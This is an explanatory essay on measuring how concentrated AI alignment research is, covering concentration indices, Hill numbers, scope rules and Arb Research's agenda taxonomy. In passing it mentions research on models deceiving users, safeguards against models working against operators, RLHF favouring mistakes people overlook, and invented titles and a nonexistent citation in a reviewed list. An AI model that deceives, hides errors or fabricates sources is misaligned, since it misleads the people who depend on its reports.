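# Measuring how concentrated alignment research is

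## What a research portfolio is and how concentration is calculated

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing large unintended harm. Many alignment researchers run experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They retrain a model to change its behaviour, trace the computations inside it, test whether it will deceive its users, or design safeguards that should work even if the model acts against its operators. Others do mathematics or philosophy, such as asking what it would mean for two agents to share a goal.

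Four kinds of institution employ these people. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own safety teams. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Non-profits include METR, which measures how long and complex a task an AI system can complete by itself. University groups publish many of the papers, and governments have entered the field through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety repeatedly names Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, as a source of money. Coefficient Giving also funded the review.

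For the 2025 edition of that review, the reviewers sorted a year of public work into about 70 agendas. An agenda is a line of research with a shared aim or method, usually spanning several papers and often several organisations. A field's research portfolio is the way its people, money or papers divide among organisations, funders and agendas. The portfolio is concentrated when a few organisations, funders or agendas account for most of the total.

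*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, complains that the field has put "all our eggs in a few approach baskets". The worry is that every research method rests on beliefs about AI systems that could turn out to be false. If most researchers use methods that rest on the same false belief, their results can agree with one another and all be wrong. Researchers who use other methods are best placed to notice the error, and there may be hardly any of them.

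Research can become concentrated without anyone planning it. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* illustrates this with two invented researchers. Alice takes on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and stops. Bob picks an easy problem, produces visible results and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most researchers end up on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. They may work at dozens of institutions, so a large number of employers is only weak evidence that the field has no shared blind spot.

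*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) borrows a distinction from Messeri and Crockett between monocultures of knowers, in which scientists share a standpoint, and monocultures of knowing, in which they share a way of doing science. Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a potential for monoculture. Ethnography can show how a community holds together, but not what fraction of the work sits in one place or whether that fraction has grown.

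Concentration can also be sensible. If one agenda is far more promising than the rest, dividing people evenly wastes most of their effort, and a small field may be unable to staff many rival schools. The same forum post that criticizes concentration concedes that the field may lack the money or time to pursue many long shots. A high concentration figure is therefore only a reason to examine a portfolio more closely.

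### Three choices behind every figure

Anyone who puts a number on concentration has chosen what to count, how to group it, and which index to apply.

Measuring a field by people, money or papers can give very different results. Iterative alignment, which the labs' post-training teams do, is the practice of adjusting a model's behaviour by repeatedly training on its outputs. Arb Research estimated its workforce at more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts part-time workers as fractions of a full-time one. The estimate for sparse coding, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into separate interpretable features, was 50 to 100 FTEs. Yet the review lists 44 papers and posts under sparse coding and only 18 under the two entries named for iterative alignment. By these figures, iterative alignment has at least five times as many FTEs as sparse coding but less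 than half as many papers and posts. Companies can improve their products without publishing how, so counting papers tends to understate the work done inside them.

The choice of how to group research matters as much. Resolution, a non-profit that announced itself in June 2026, brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside models during training. In a count by organisation, people who used to belong to two employers now belong to one. A count by agenda may not change, since Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets. Tuomisto, writing on biodiversity, defines diversity as the effective number of types into which someone has classified the things in a dataset, so diversity depends on the classification.

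Arb's reviewers let the same person or paper appear under several agendas. That is reasonable in a directory, but shares in a concentration calculation have to add up to one. The analyst must therefore either split such a paper among its agendas or assign it to a single one, and should say which method they used.

### From shares to an effective number

Suppose the analyst has sorted a field into n categories and written down the amount in each: x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, in people, dollars or papers. The share of category i is its amount divided by the total:

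pᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The simplest index is the top-three share, the sum of the three largest shares. But it ignores how the total is divided among the three, so a field where they are 50, 5 and 5 percent has the same top-three share, 60 percent, as one where each is 20 percent.

The Herfindahl index uses every category. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large categories disproportionate weight. A category with half the field contributes 0.25 to H, 100 times as much as a category with a twentieth of the field, which contributes 0.0025. H is the probability that two researchers drawn at random, with replacement, are in the same category. It ranges from 1/n, when all n categories are equal, to 1, when one category contains the whole field.

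That floor can make H misleadingly high when there are few categories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives authorship-adjusted counts of papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025: 438 from academic institutions and 255 from corporate ones. The shares are 63 and 37 percent, so H is 0.53. This is close to the minimum of 0.5 for two categories, which applies however many institutions are in each.

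Economists devised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for markets, and other fields have adopted it. *The software space of science* (2026), for example, uses it to measure whether a discipline's specialised software comes from a few families of tools or from many. Antitrust agencies write shares as percentages rather than fractions, which multiplies the result by 10,000. In an example on the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market give 2,600 points, or 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1.

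Few people have a feel for what 0.26 means. The effective number translates it. If D categories are exactly equal, each has a share of 1/D, and H is D × (1/D)², which simplifies to 1/D. Setting 1/D equal to the H that the analyst observed and solving for D gives

D = 1/H

So the four-firm market is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms. In *Entropy and diversity*, a 2006 paper for ecologists, Jost argued that any diversity index should be converted this way before it is interpreted. His example is Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about the species of a randomly chosen animal. A community of eight equally common species has an entropy of 3.0 (in base two), and a community of sixteen has 4.0. The second is intuitively twice as diverse, and the effective numbers, 8 and 16, reflect that.

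The choice of squares is a convention, and a different power gives a different sensitivity to small categories. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that several familiar measures belong to one continuum, which ecologists now call the Hill numbers. The analyst picks an order q, zero or greater, and computes

D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 every category present contributes exactly 1, whatever its size, and the result is a bare count. At q = 2 the formula reduces to 1/H. At q = 1 the exponent would require division by zero, but the formula approaches a definite limit as q nears 1:

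D(1) = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

At q = 1, D(q) is the exponential of Shannon entropy. Jost prefers this order because it weights each category exactly by its share, whereas orders below 1 favour rare categories and orders above 1 favour common ones. As q grows without limit, D(q) approaches 1 divided by the largest share, so in the limit it depends only on the biggest category.

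### Ten agendas, two portfolios

Suppose 180 researchers work on ten agendas. In an even portfolio, each agenda has 18 people. In a lopsided one, a single agenda has 90 people and the other nine have 10 each, so the largest agenda's share is 1/2 and each of the others has 1/18. The Herfindahl index, H, of the even portfolio is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. For the lopsided one it is 0.5² + 9 × (1/18)² = 0.25 + 0.028, or about 0.28, and 1/H is 3.6.

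| Measure | Even portfolio | Lopsided portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agendas (order 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Top-three share | 30% | 61% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Effective number, infinite order | 10 | 2 |

Counting agendas gives 10 both times, so "the field has dozens of agendas" is a poor reply to someone who thinks it is concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a real example from the AI industry. For the 740 companies it covers in computing and hardware, the index of recorded business ties is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies. Concentration across the whole network rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as the number of companies grew. Alignment research could likewise become more concentrated while adding agendas every year.

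The three effective numbers for the lopsided portfolio, 6, 3.6 and 2, are all correct. They differ in how much weight they give the nine small agendas. The choice of order can reverse a comparison. The Justice Department's four-firm market has effective numbers of about 4.0 at order 1/2, 3.9 at order 1 and 3.8 at order 2, so the research portfolio is more diverse than the market at order 1/2 but less diverse at orders 1 and 2. For this reason, Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting D(q) against q and treating the whole curve as the description. Someone who has room for only two numbers can report orders 1 and 2, but should never compare an order 1 figure from one study with an order 2 figure from another.

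Higher orders have the practical advantage of being less sensitive to an incomplete survey. Small agendas are the easiest to miss, and Arb's reviewers admit that they mostly capture work that is already legible enough to write a paper on. If the survey of the lopsided field had missed ten agendas with one researcher each, adding them would double the count from 10 to 20, but would raise the order 1 figure only from 6 to 7.6 and the order 2 figure from 3.6 to 4.0.

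Competition law has thresholds for concentration, but there is no reason why they should apply to research, because lost competition between sellers is a different harm from a mistake that a whole field shares. The Department of Justice calls a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. By this standard, the even portfolio is at the bottom of the moderate range, and the lopsided one, at about 2,800 points, is highly concentrated. The Department uses these thresholds to judge mergers. Under its *Guideline 1*, a merger that adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is presumed to substantially lessen competition. The index is more reliable for comparing one field with itself over time, using the same count and the same grouping.

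### Categories that are alike

All the formulas above take only shares as input, so an analyst who uses them assumes that every pair of categories is equally different. Leinster and Cobbold point out that this looks odd to outsiders. By the usual indices, a community of six dramatically different species is no more diverse than one of six barnacle species.

In alignment research, this assumption makes the result depend on how agendas are labeled. Suppose an analyst lists the 90-person agenda in the lopsided portfolio as three agendas of 30 people. H falls from 0.28 to 0.11 and the effective number rises from 3.6 to 9, though no researcher's work has changed. The better figure is 9 if the three groups work in different ways, but 3.6 is closer to the truth if they use the same technique on slightly different problems. Leinster and Cobbold's version of the effective number also takes a score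 from 0 to 1 for how similar each pair of categories is, but someone still has to decide how alike two agendas are.

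## Deciding which work counts as alignment research

Calculating any share of alignment research requires deciding which work belongs to the field, and that decision can change the result more than the choice of concentration index. For example, the largest approach has about 45 percent of the field's people under one defensible rule, while another excludes those people from the field entirely.

Analysts decide which work counts as alignment research in three main ways. Some define a scope and judge each piece of work against it, some count the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and others search databases for papers that contain particular words.

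### Writing down a scope

The 2025 edition of Arb Research's review covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. This includes training models to follow instructions, giving them good values, and control, which means designing safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. The reviewers left out misuse, policy, security, AI rights and general tests of what models can do.

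Others define the field's scope very differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has sections on the downstream impact of AI systems and on secure infrastructure for evaluations, so it includes security work that Arb's reviewers do not cover. Some academics use "alignment" much more narrowly. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, describes it as primarily reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Arb's reviewers clearly count someone who builds safeguards against a hostile model as part of the field, but that person would be at its edge under Chalkidis's usage.

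A written scope still leaves a lot to judgement. Arb's reviewers say they ignore misuse, yet one of their sections lists tests of whether models know how to make biological or chemical weapons. They also set aside general capability tests, but list 34 outputs under capability evaluations. Both sections make sense, since testing for dangerous abilities is a form of the "risk awareness" that the scope includes. But a second analyst who had only the scope statement might well have excluded them.

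When Gavin Leech of Arb Research compiled the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), he wanted to list only technical alignment work. People pointed out that this would exclude most of what researchers were doing, including evaluations and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), which are safety work but not alignment. So he widened the list to technical safety for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A concentration figure for the strict list would have covered a much smaller field.

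The main weakness of this method is that reviewers can only apply a scope to work they know about. Leech included an agenda in the 2023 list if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. He said he did not look for secret work, or for academics and ordinary labs that don't frame their work as alignment. One reader commented that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is going on outside the label, for example in differential geometry or control theory, and that the field will absorb it once someone notices the connection. If this is right, a list of self-described alignment work leaves out much of the diversity that people hope to find when they measure concentration, and reviewers can't add the missing work until someone notices its relevance.

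### The dispute over sixteen grants

A commenter on the 2023 review complained that its list favoured projects familiar to readers of LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, and so reinforced a bubble. The commenter's main example was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme of the US National Science Foundation. The programme had already funded 16 projects at American universities with $250,000 to $800,000 each, for a total of between $4 million and $12.8 million.

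The reviewer replied that only one of the grant recipients, Sharon Li, seemed to be doing work relevant to AGI, and asked for corrections. The commenter objected that the sharp line between safety for AGI and safety for present systems is controversial, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for one, does not accept it. The commenter added that the Foundation ran the programme with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose staff helped to evaluate the proposals and were unlikely to have chosen many irrelevant ones. Going by the abstracts, the commenter thought that most of the 16 were potentially relevant.

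The programme therefore contributes either one alignment project or at least nine, depending on who decides. Both people relied on impressions, but 16 projects are few enough for someone to read carefully. The choice matters most for a count by organisation, because the grants went to university teams and counting their work as alignment research would spread the field across more employers.

Open Philanthropy's involvement is fair evidence that the projects are relevant, but it would be a bad rule for deciding which work to count when measuring concentration. If work counts as alignment research when a particular funder approves of it, that funder will look dominant even if it isn't.

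### Counting safety organisations

An analyst can avoid most of these arguments by counting the people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The count is quick, and someone else can repeat it next year with the same list. But an employer's name is a poor guide to what its staff do.

The rule most clearly omits university researchers, because most of them work in ordinary computer science departments. It leaves out all 16 of the Foundation's teams, including the one the reviewer thought was relevant.

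Starting from a list of well-known safety organisations also covers China badly. Arb's reviewers say that the academic AI safety scene there is growing, but a Western analyst can easily overlook it. Even their own review, which is organised by topic, lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment as a cross-reference under an agenda that other people run. A list of well-known organisations would probably omit the laboratory altogether.

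Names also change. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, so a rule that searches for the word "safety" would drop it even if all its staff had kept the same jobs. Arb's reviewers found no named successor to Superalignment, OpenAI's former team for aligning very capable systems. A count of named teams would record a loss even if the researchers had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company.

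A count of work labeled "alignment" can also rise without any increase in alignment research, because the label can attract people doing something else. In the 2023 review, Leech complained that the term had become famous enough that people were misusing it because it attracted money and goodwill. He added that researchers had already half-abandoned "AI safety" because its meaning had drifted for similar reasons.

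### Searching the literature

A database search depends less on whom the analyst knows. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers. Following citations outward from 11 influential papers, a method called snowball sampling, added another 117.

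They then screened the papers by title and abstract, and then by reading them in full. They dropped any that were not mainly about AI, did not cite the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. The final set had 383 papers, about one in seven of those they started with.

The field looks very different in these papers than in Arb's review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types, of which the most common is noise and outliers in data and the rarest is undesirable behaviour. The rarest type includes work on corrigibility, or whether an AI system will let people correct it, which has its own section in Arb's review.

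Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than concern about existential risk. The papers they reviewed show that many people work on concrete safety problems in current systems. They are weaker evidence of how the field divides, because the search words strongly influenced which papers they found. A search for "robust" finds studies of how well random forests and support vector machines, two older kinds of machine learning, perform on noisy data. The screening for a safety motive must have removed some of these studies, but enough remained to form one of the four main clusters in the literature.

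The searchable literature also omits much alignment research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they mostly excluded preprints and did not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where much of this research first appears. They ran the search on 1 November 2023, so their 2025 paper describes the field as it was more than a year earlier.

A broad search can return many papers that aren't about alignment. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers published from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including fairness, privacy, interpretability and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Among the most frequent keywords were decision trees (1,017 papers), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*.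 A portfolio calculated from these papers would mostly describe applied machine learning.

Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90 percent of a sample of the results were relevant. This figure measures how much of the retrieved material was relevant, but not how much relevant work the search missed. They also left out verifiability because they could not write a query that returned clean results, so the set of areas partly reflects what is easy to search for. They warned that considerable interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts. MIRI, a non-profit that studied the theory of alignment, had decided not to publish most of its research.

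Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many relevant papers a search missed. Suppose a search finds 400 papers, a list made by experts has 300, and 100 papers are on both. The search found a third of the experts' papers. If it also found a third of all relevant papers, there are about 1,200, and 600 of them are on neither list. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but famous papers are more likely to be on both, so the true total is probably higher. The method also can't count research that companies don't publish.

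### Is iterative alignment part of the field?

The boundary of alignment research also matters most for unpublished work inside companies. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer's post-training team turns it into a usable assistant, mainly by iterative alignment. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do this work, but qualifies the estimate with "in some sense". A separate count of people known for technical AI safety, including members of known groups, comes to about 620. Using 500 for post-training, the combined total is about 1,120, and post-training makes up about 45 percent of it.

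The three rules treat these 500 people differently. Arb's scope includes them. A count of safety organisations leaves out nearly all of them, because post-training teams are part of product companies and usually don't have "safety" in their names. A literature search finds only what they publish, and Arb's entries for iterative alignment contain only about 2 percent of the review's roughly 800 links.

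This estimate is rough. "More than 500" is a minimum, so the share could be higher. Some safety researchers at the labs may be in both counts, and removing the overlap would also raise the share. If 100 people were in both, the total would be 1,020 and iterative alignment's share would be 49 percent. But "in some sense" is vague, so it is unclear how much of each person's work relates to safety.

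To see the effect on an effective number, suppose the other 620 people are spread evenly over 20 agendas, 31 in each. This assumption is invented, and it is generous because real agendas are uneven in size.

| Iterative alignment staff who count | Field total | Their share | Effective number, order 1 | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 100 (one in five) | 720 | 14% | 19.7 | 17.7 |
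| 500 | 1,120 | 45% | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,620 | 62% | 6.1 | 2.6 |

Every row covers the same 620 people in the same jobs. But an analyst who leaves out the post-training teams will report a field with 20 equal agendas, while one who includes all 500 people on those teams will report the equivalent of fewer than five at order 2.

The last row uses an older estimate from the 2023 review, which put the same category, then called "prosaic alignment", at about 1,000 FTEs. The later, lower figure does not show that the workforce halved in two years, because both figures are guesses about people whose job titles do not mention alignment, and the AI industry grew rapidly over that period.

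This work can reasonably be called product development. Leech described it in 2023 as "not really an agenda" and listed its funders as big technology companies and venture capitalists. Companies would need to train chatbots to follow instructions even if nobody worried about future AI systems, because customers would not pay for a chatbot that ignored their instructions. Arb's scope also depends on what the work is intended to prevent, and a typical post-training engineer may be trying to prevent bad reviews of the product.

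*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) contains a rule that would deal with this. It compares alignment with two centuries of work on steam engine safety, and counts only people whose work was mainly devoted to improving safety, not those who merely had to meet safety standards and occasionally improved something. Applied to AI, this rule would include an engineer who spends the year training a model not to deceive its users, but leave out one who spends it improving the model's formatting. It is hard to apply from outside, because the two engineers may be on the same team and use the same code. It also doesn't separate research from other safety work, so the steam engine estimate includes thousands of boiler inspectors.

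One argument for including iterative alignment is that it fits the usual definition of alignment. Some researchers also use post-training explicitly as a safety method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems working as researchers could devise post-training methods that reduce problems such as deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, across ten kinds of failure. It would be strange to count this project but exclude the same work when a lab employee does it on a commercial model.

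*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. If post-training teams are responsible for much of that improvement, a portfolio that excludes their work omits some of the field's main results.

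Many critics think iterative alignment will fail on more capable systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a forum post, argues that RLHF makes problems less visible, because people systematically overlook some mistakes and a process that rewards whatever people approve of will favour those mistakes. This is a serious objection to the method, but a weak reason to leave the work out of the count. If the critics are right, the 500 people are the best example of a large group relying on one false belief, and excluding them makes the field look safer than it is.

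Leech judged in 2025 that iterative alignment was still the world's de facto strategy. Companies optimise a model's outputs with a stack of techniques that everyone admits are individually weak. A 2023 forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, called this kind of plan probably the closest thing to a plausible one, and described the lack of anything better as embarrassing. If they are right, any measure of what the world is relying on has to include the post-training teams. There is more reason to look at the other 620 people separately when asking where an alternative might come from.

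The decision also affects which Chinese engineers count. Arb's reviewers think Chinese AI companies often do not try to make their models safe, and release the weights as soon as post-training finishes. These companies' engineers still do post-training, so they count if the test is technique, but many would be excluded if the test is purpose. An analyst who includes Western post-training teams because of their technique cannot consistently exclude Chinese ones because of their motives.

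### Running a narrow and a wide count

No rule suits every purpose, so the best approach is to use two and show how much difference the choice makes.

1. Write the rule in a sentence or two, and say whether it depends on purpose, technique, employer or search words. A stranger should be able to apply it.
2. Try the rule on difficult cases before counting anything. Post-training staff, the 16 National Science Foundation projects, tests for weapons knowledge and Chinese university groups make a good starting set. Have two people classify the same sample separately, and rewrite the rule if they often disagree. Publish the decisions.
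3. Make a narrow count of people whose work is mainly devoted to safety. Then make a wide count that adds everyone whose technical work changes how models behave, whatever their motive.
4. Use the same rules for every year in a comparison. If a rule has to change, recount the earlier years.
5. Report both results, and name the group that accounts for most of the gap. If the field looks concentrated under both rules, the boundary is not worth arguing about any further.

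For 2025, the report could give results with and without post-training staff. With them, the field has roughly 1,120 people, about 45 percent of whom work on iterative alignment. Without them, it has about 620 people, and a different agenda is the largest.

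## Sorting the work into agendas

After deciding which work belongs to the field, an analyst has to assign each piece to a category. Doing this from scratch means reading hundreds of papers, so it is easier to start from an existing list. Arb Research's 2025 table is the natural candidate, but an analyst can use it to argue that the field is as varied as one with 42 equal agendas or one with fewer than five.

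### From donor guides to an index of agendas

Before 2022, a forum writer known as Larks published a yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to help donors choose among organisations. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview, was also organised by group. Its table lists each group, the problem it was working on, its approach and its rough size. Truthful AI, for example, had about ten people on one project to create standards and datasets for measuring whether models are truthful.

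Such lists suit donors, who give money to organisations rather than to methods. They are awkward for measuring how varied the research is, because two groups that use the same technique get two rows.

In 2023 Gavin Leech compiled the first of Arb's reviews, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, and sorted the work by agenda instead. In it he argued that nobody can optimise an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. Existing maps were mostly too old, and researchers had no shared knowledge of which projects their colleagues had abandoned or renamed. He added that, unlike Larks, he was not mainly trying to direct donations.

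That edition had about 200 links. The next, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, had about 300, and its reviewers, technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), spent about an hour on each entry. (The first two names are forum pseudonyms.) The 2025 edition has about 800 links and took about two hours per entry. Its reviewers have since said they are thinking of updating the list continuously instead of once a year.

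### How the reviewers built the 2025 list

The 2025 edition covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the reviewers followed roughly these steps.

1. They collected every preprint on the server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and every LessWrong post about AI. They added the link collections of four people who follow the field, a year of Twitter, and the pages of several conferences and workshops.
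2. A language model removed irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. It missed things systematically, so the reviewers went through what remained by hand and reclassified it.
3. They drafted a set of agendas from the previous year's list and their own knowledge, divided about 70 agendas among the team, and split or merged many of them along the way. They also asked an AI to rebuild the categories from the papers upwards, and tried automated clustering, but neither worked well.
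4. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages. The reviewers then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives two sets of totals for this process that don't quite match. In one place the reviewers say they included about 700 of more than 2,000 links, and in another that they scraped over 3,000 and published about 800. They therefore kept roughly a quarter to a third of what they collected.

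How a paper gets into the pool matters more for measuring concentration. The reviewers consider everything the 120 chosen researchers write, but they find anyone else's preprint only if its abstract contains one of three phrases. If the 120 know one another and work on similar things, the list will make the field look narrower than it is.

Two hours per entry is also very little for the largest agendas. Red-teaming, which means attacking current models to see how they fail, has 57 papers and posts, so if the two hours included reading them, each got about two minutes. That is long enough to sort most papers by their abstracts, but not to find out whether two papers that use different terms share the same method.

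### Forty-two agendas or four and a half

The review's public table has a row for each agenda with the number of outputs under it. In this section, a listing is one appearance of a paper or post under an agenda. The table also has rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which have to be removed because they group work by employer rather than by topic. That leaves 74 agendas with 772 listings.

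The four largest agendas are

- red-teaming, with 57 listings;
- sparse coding, with 44;
- capability evaluations, with 34;
- reverse engineering, which takes a model apart into working components, with 33.

To get the effective number at order 2, the analyst squares each of the 74 counts and adds the results, which gives 14,242. Dividing by the square of the total, 772² = 595,984, gives a Herfindahl index of 0.0239. The effective number is the inverse of the index, 1/0.0239, or about 42. The four largest agendas have 22 percent of the listings but contribute 52 percent of the index.

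The table also sorts the 74 agendas into seven sections. In black-box work, researchers try to understand and change a model's behaviour without looking inside it. White-box work is interpretability. Safety by construction means designing systems with some assurance about their outputs. "Make AI solve it" covers the use of AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems.

| Section | Agendas | Listings | Share | Share squared |
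|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | 25 | 222 | 28.8% | 0.0827 |
| White-box safety | 14 | 202 | 26.2% | 0.0685 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 23.7% | 0.0562 |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8.4% | 0.0071 |
| Multi-agent | 6 | 62 | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Make AI solve it | 5 | 25 | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 1.7% | 0.0003 |
| Total | 74 | 772 | 100% | 0.2222 |

The effective number of sections is 1/0.2222, or 4.5. Two listings drawn at random share an agenda about one time in 42 and a section more than one time in five.

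Most of the gap between 42 and 4.5 comes from the number of categories. The effective number can be at most 74 for the 74 agendas and at most 7 for the seven sections. It reaches 57 percent of the maximum for agendas and 64 percent for sections, so by this standard the work is spread slightly more evenly across sections than across agendas. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so someone could quote 42 to call the field diverse or 4.5 to call it concentrated.

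Other groupings are just as reasonable. The reviewers put five agendas under the heading "model psychology", including character training and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in general. They put another five under "better data". Treating each heading as a single agenda lowers the effective number from 42 to 33.

The reviewers could also have chosen a different set of sections from the seven they used. In 2025 they gave evaluations a separate section because there was so much work on them. If they had put evaluations under black-box safety, which would be natural because most evaluations only test a model's behaviour, the effective number by section would be 2.8.

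| Grouping of the same 772 listings | Categories | Effective number, order 1 | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agenda separate | 74 | 56 | 42 |
| Model psychology and better data merged | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| Seven sections | 7 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Evaluations merged into black-box safety | 6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

An effective number for alignment research therefore means little without the list of categories used to calculate it. But however the work is grouped, evaluations, interpretability and black-box work on current models make up almost four-fifths of the listings.

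### A rival taxonomy

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* is a useful check because its author drew it up separately. The author, a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, warned that the taxonomy was probably biased towards the areas they knew best. It has 27 topics in seven groups, plus four that the author considers less closely associated with safety, such as fairness and user interface design.

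Each scheme is more detailed than the other in some areas. Arb's reviewers have twelve agendas for evaluations, while the CHAI scheme covers most of that work with two topics, benchmarking and red-teaming. Multi-agent alignment is a whole section for Arb but one of the CHAI scheme's 27 topics. The CHAI scheme has separate topics for formal verification, program synthesis and neuro-symbolic methods, while Arb's nearest equivalent is a single agenda with five listings. The CHAI scheme also has topics for privacy, model theft and watermarking, most of which Arb's scope excludes.

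The table below is a rough attempt to sort Arb's 772 listings into the seven CHAI groups, moving whole agendas at a time.

| CHAI group | Arb's entries | Listings |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, red-teaming, monitoring, containment | All evaluations, control, safeguards, chain-of-thought monitoring | 228 |
| Interpretability and model editing | All white-box work, unlearning | 220 |
| Objectives, oversight, multi-agent alignment | Multi-agent, make AI solve it, the rest of black-box safety | 211 |
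| Formal methods and agent foundations | Theory, safety by construction | 78 |
| Data, fine-tuning, watermarking | Data filtering, data quality, synthetic data, hyperstition | 21 |
| Distribution shift, uncertainty, safe reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning safety | 11 |
| Attacks and defences, privacy, model theft | Data-poisoning defence | 3 |

(Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Hyperstition studies look at how stories about AI in the training data affect the way models behave.)

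The effective number is 3.9, compared with 4.5 for Arb's own sections. But the placement of red-teaming is hard to defend. Many of its 57 listings are about jailbreaks, which the CHAI author gives as an example under adversarial attacks, a topic in a different group from red-teaming. Moving this one agenda to the attacks group raises the effective number to 4.5.

The two schemes agree fairly well on the broad categories, even though they draw the boundaries in different places. This is only mild evidence that the field really has three large blocks of work, because both authors are describing the same community in the same year and probably share some habits of classification.

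Other schemes set out what their authors think people should work on. The 2026 research priorities from Singapore AISI came out of a meeting in May that was meant to drive public and private investment in safety research. A call for proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million across 21 research areas. Categories in these schemes may have hardly anyone working in them, which makes the schemes good for finding gaps. An analyst who uses them to classify existing work should keep the empty categories in the published table, even though they contribute nothing to the effective number.

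### Errors and repeats in the list

A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for promising but overlooked alignment ideas, noticed that all three outputs listed for it had invented titles, including "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The links led to real work by the company, whose actual papers have titles like "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models". The reviewers had also cited a critique of the company's approach that seems not to exist, with a web address that was plainly a placeholder.

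The commenter thought a language model had made up the titles and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers said in the comments that they had written the review entirely themselves but had used language models for small tasks, including extracting paper details and formatting the final text. An error in one of those tasks would explain a wrong title on a correct link, but not the nonexistent critique.

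The three false titles don't affect the count, because each stood for a real output. But neither the ten friends nor the 50 experts caught the error before publication, so anyone who relies on the table should check it. A random sample is enough. If the titles of 60 listings all match their links, the true error rate is probably below 5 percent.

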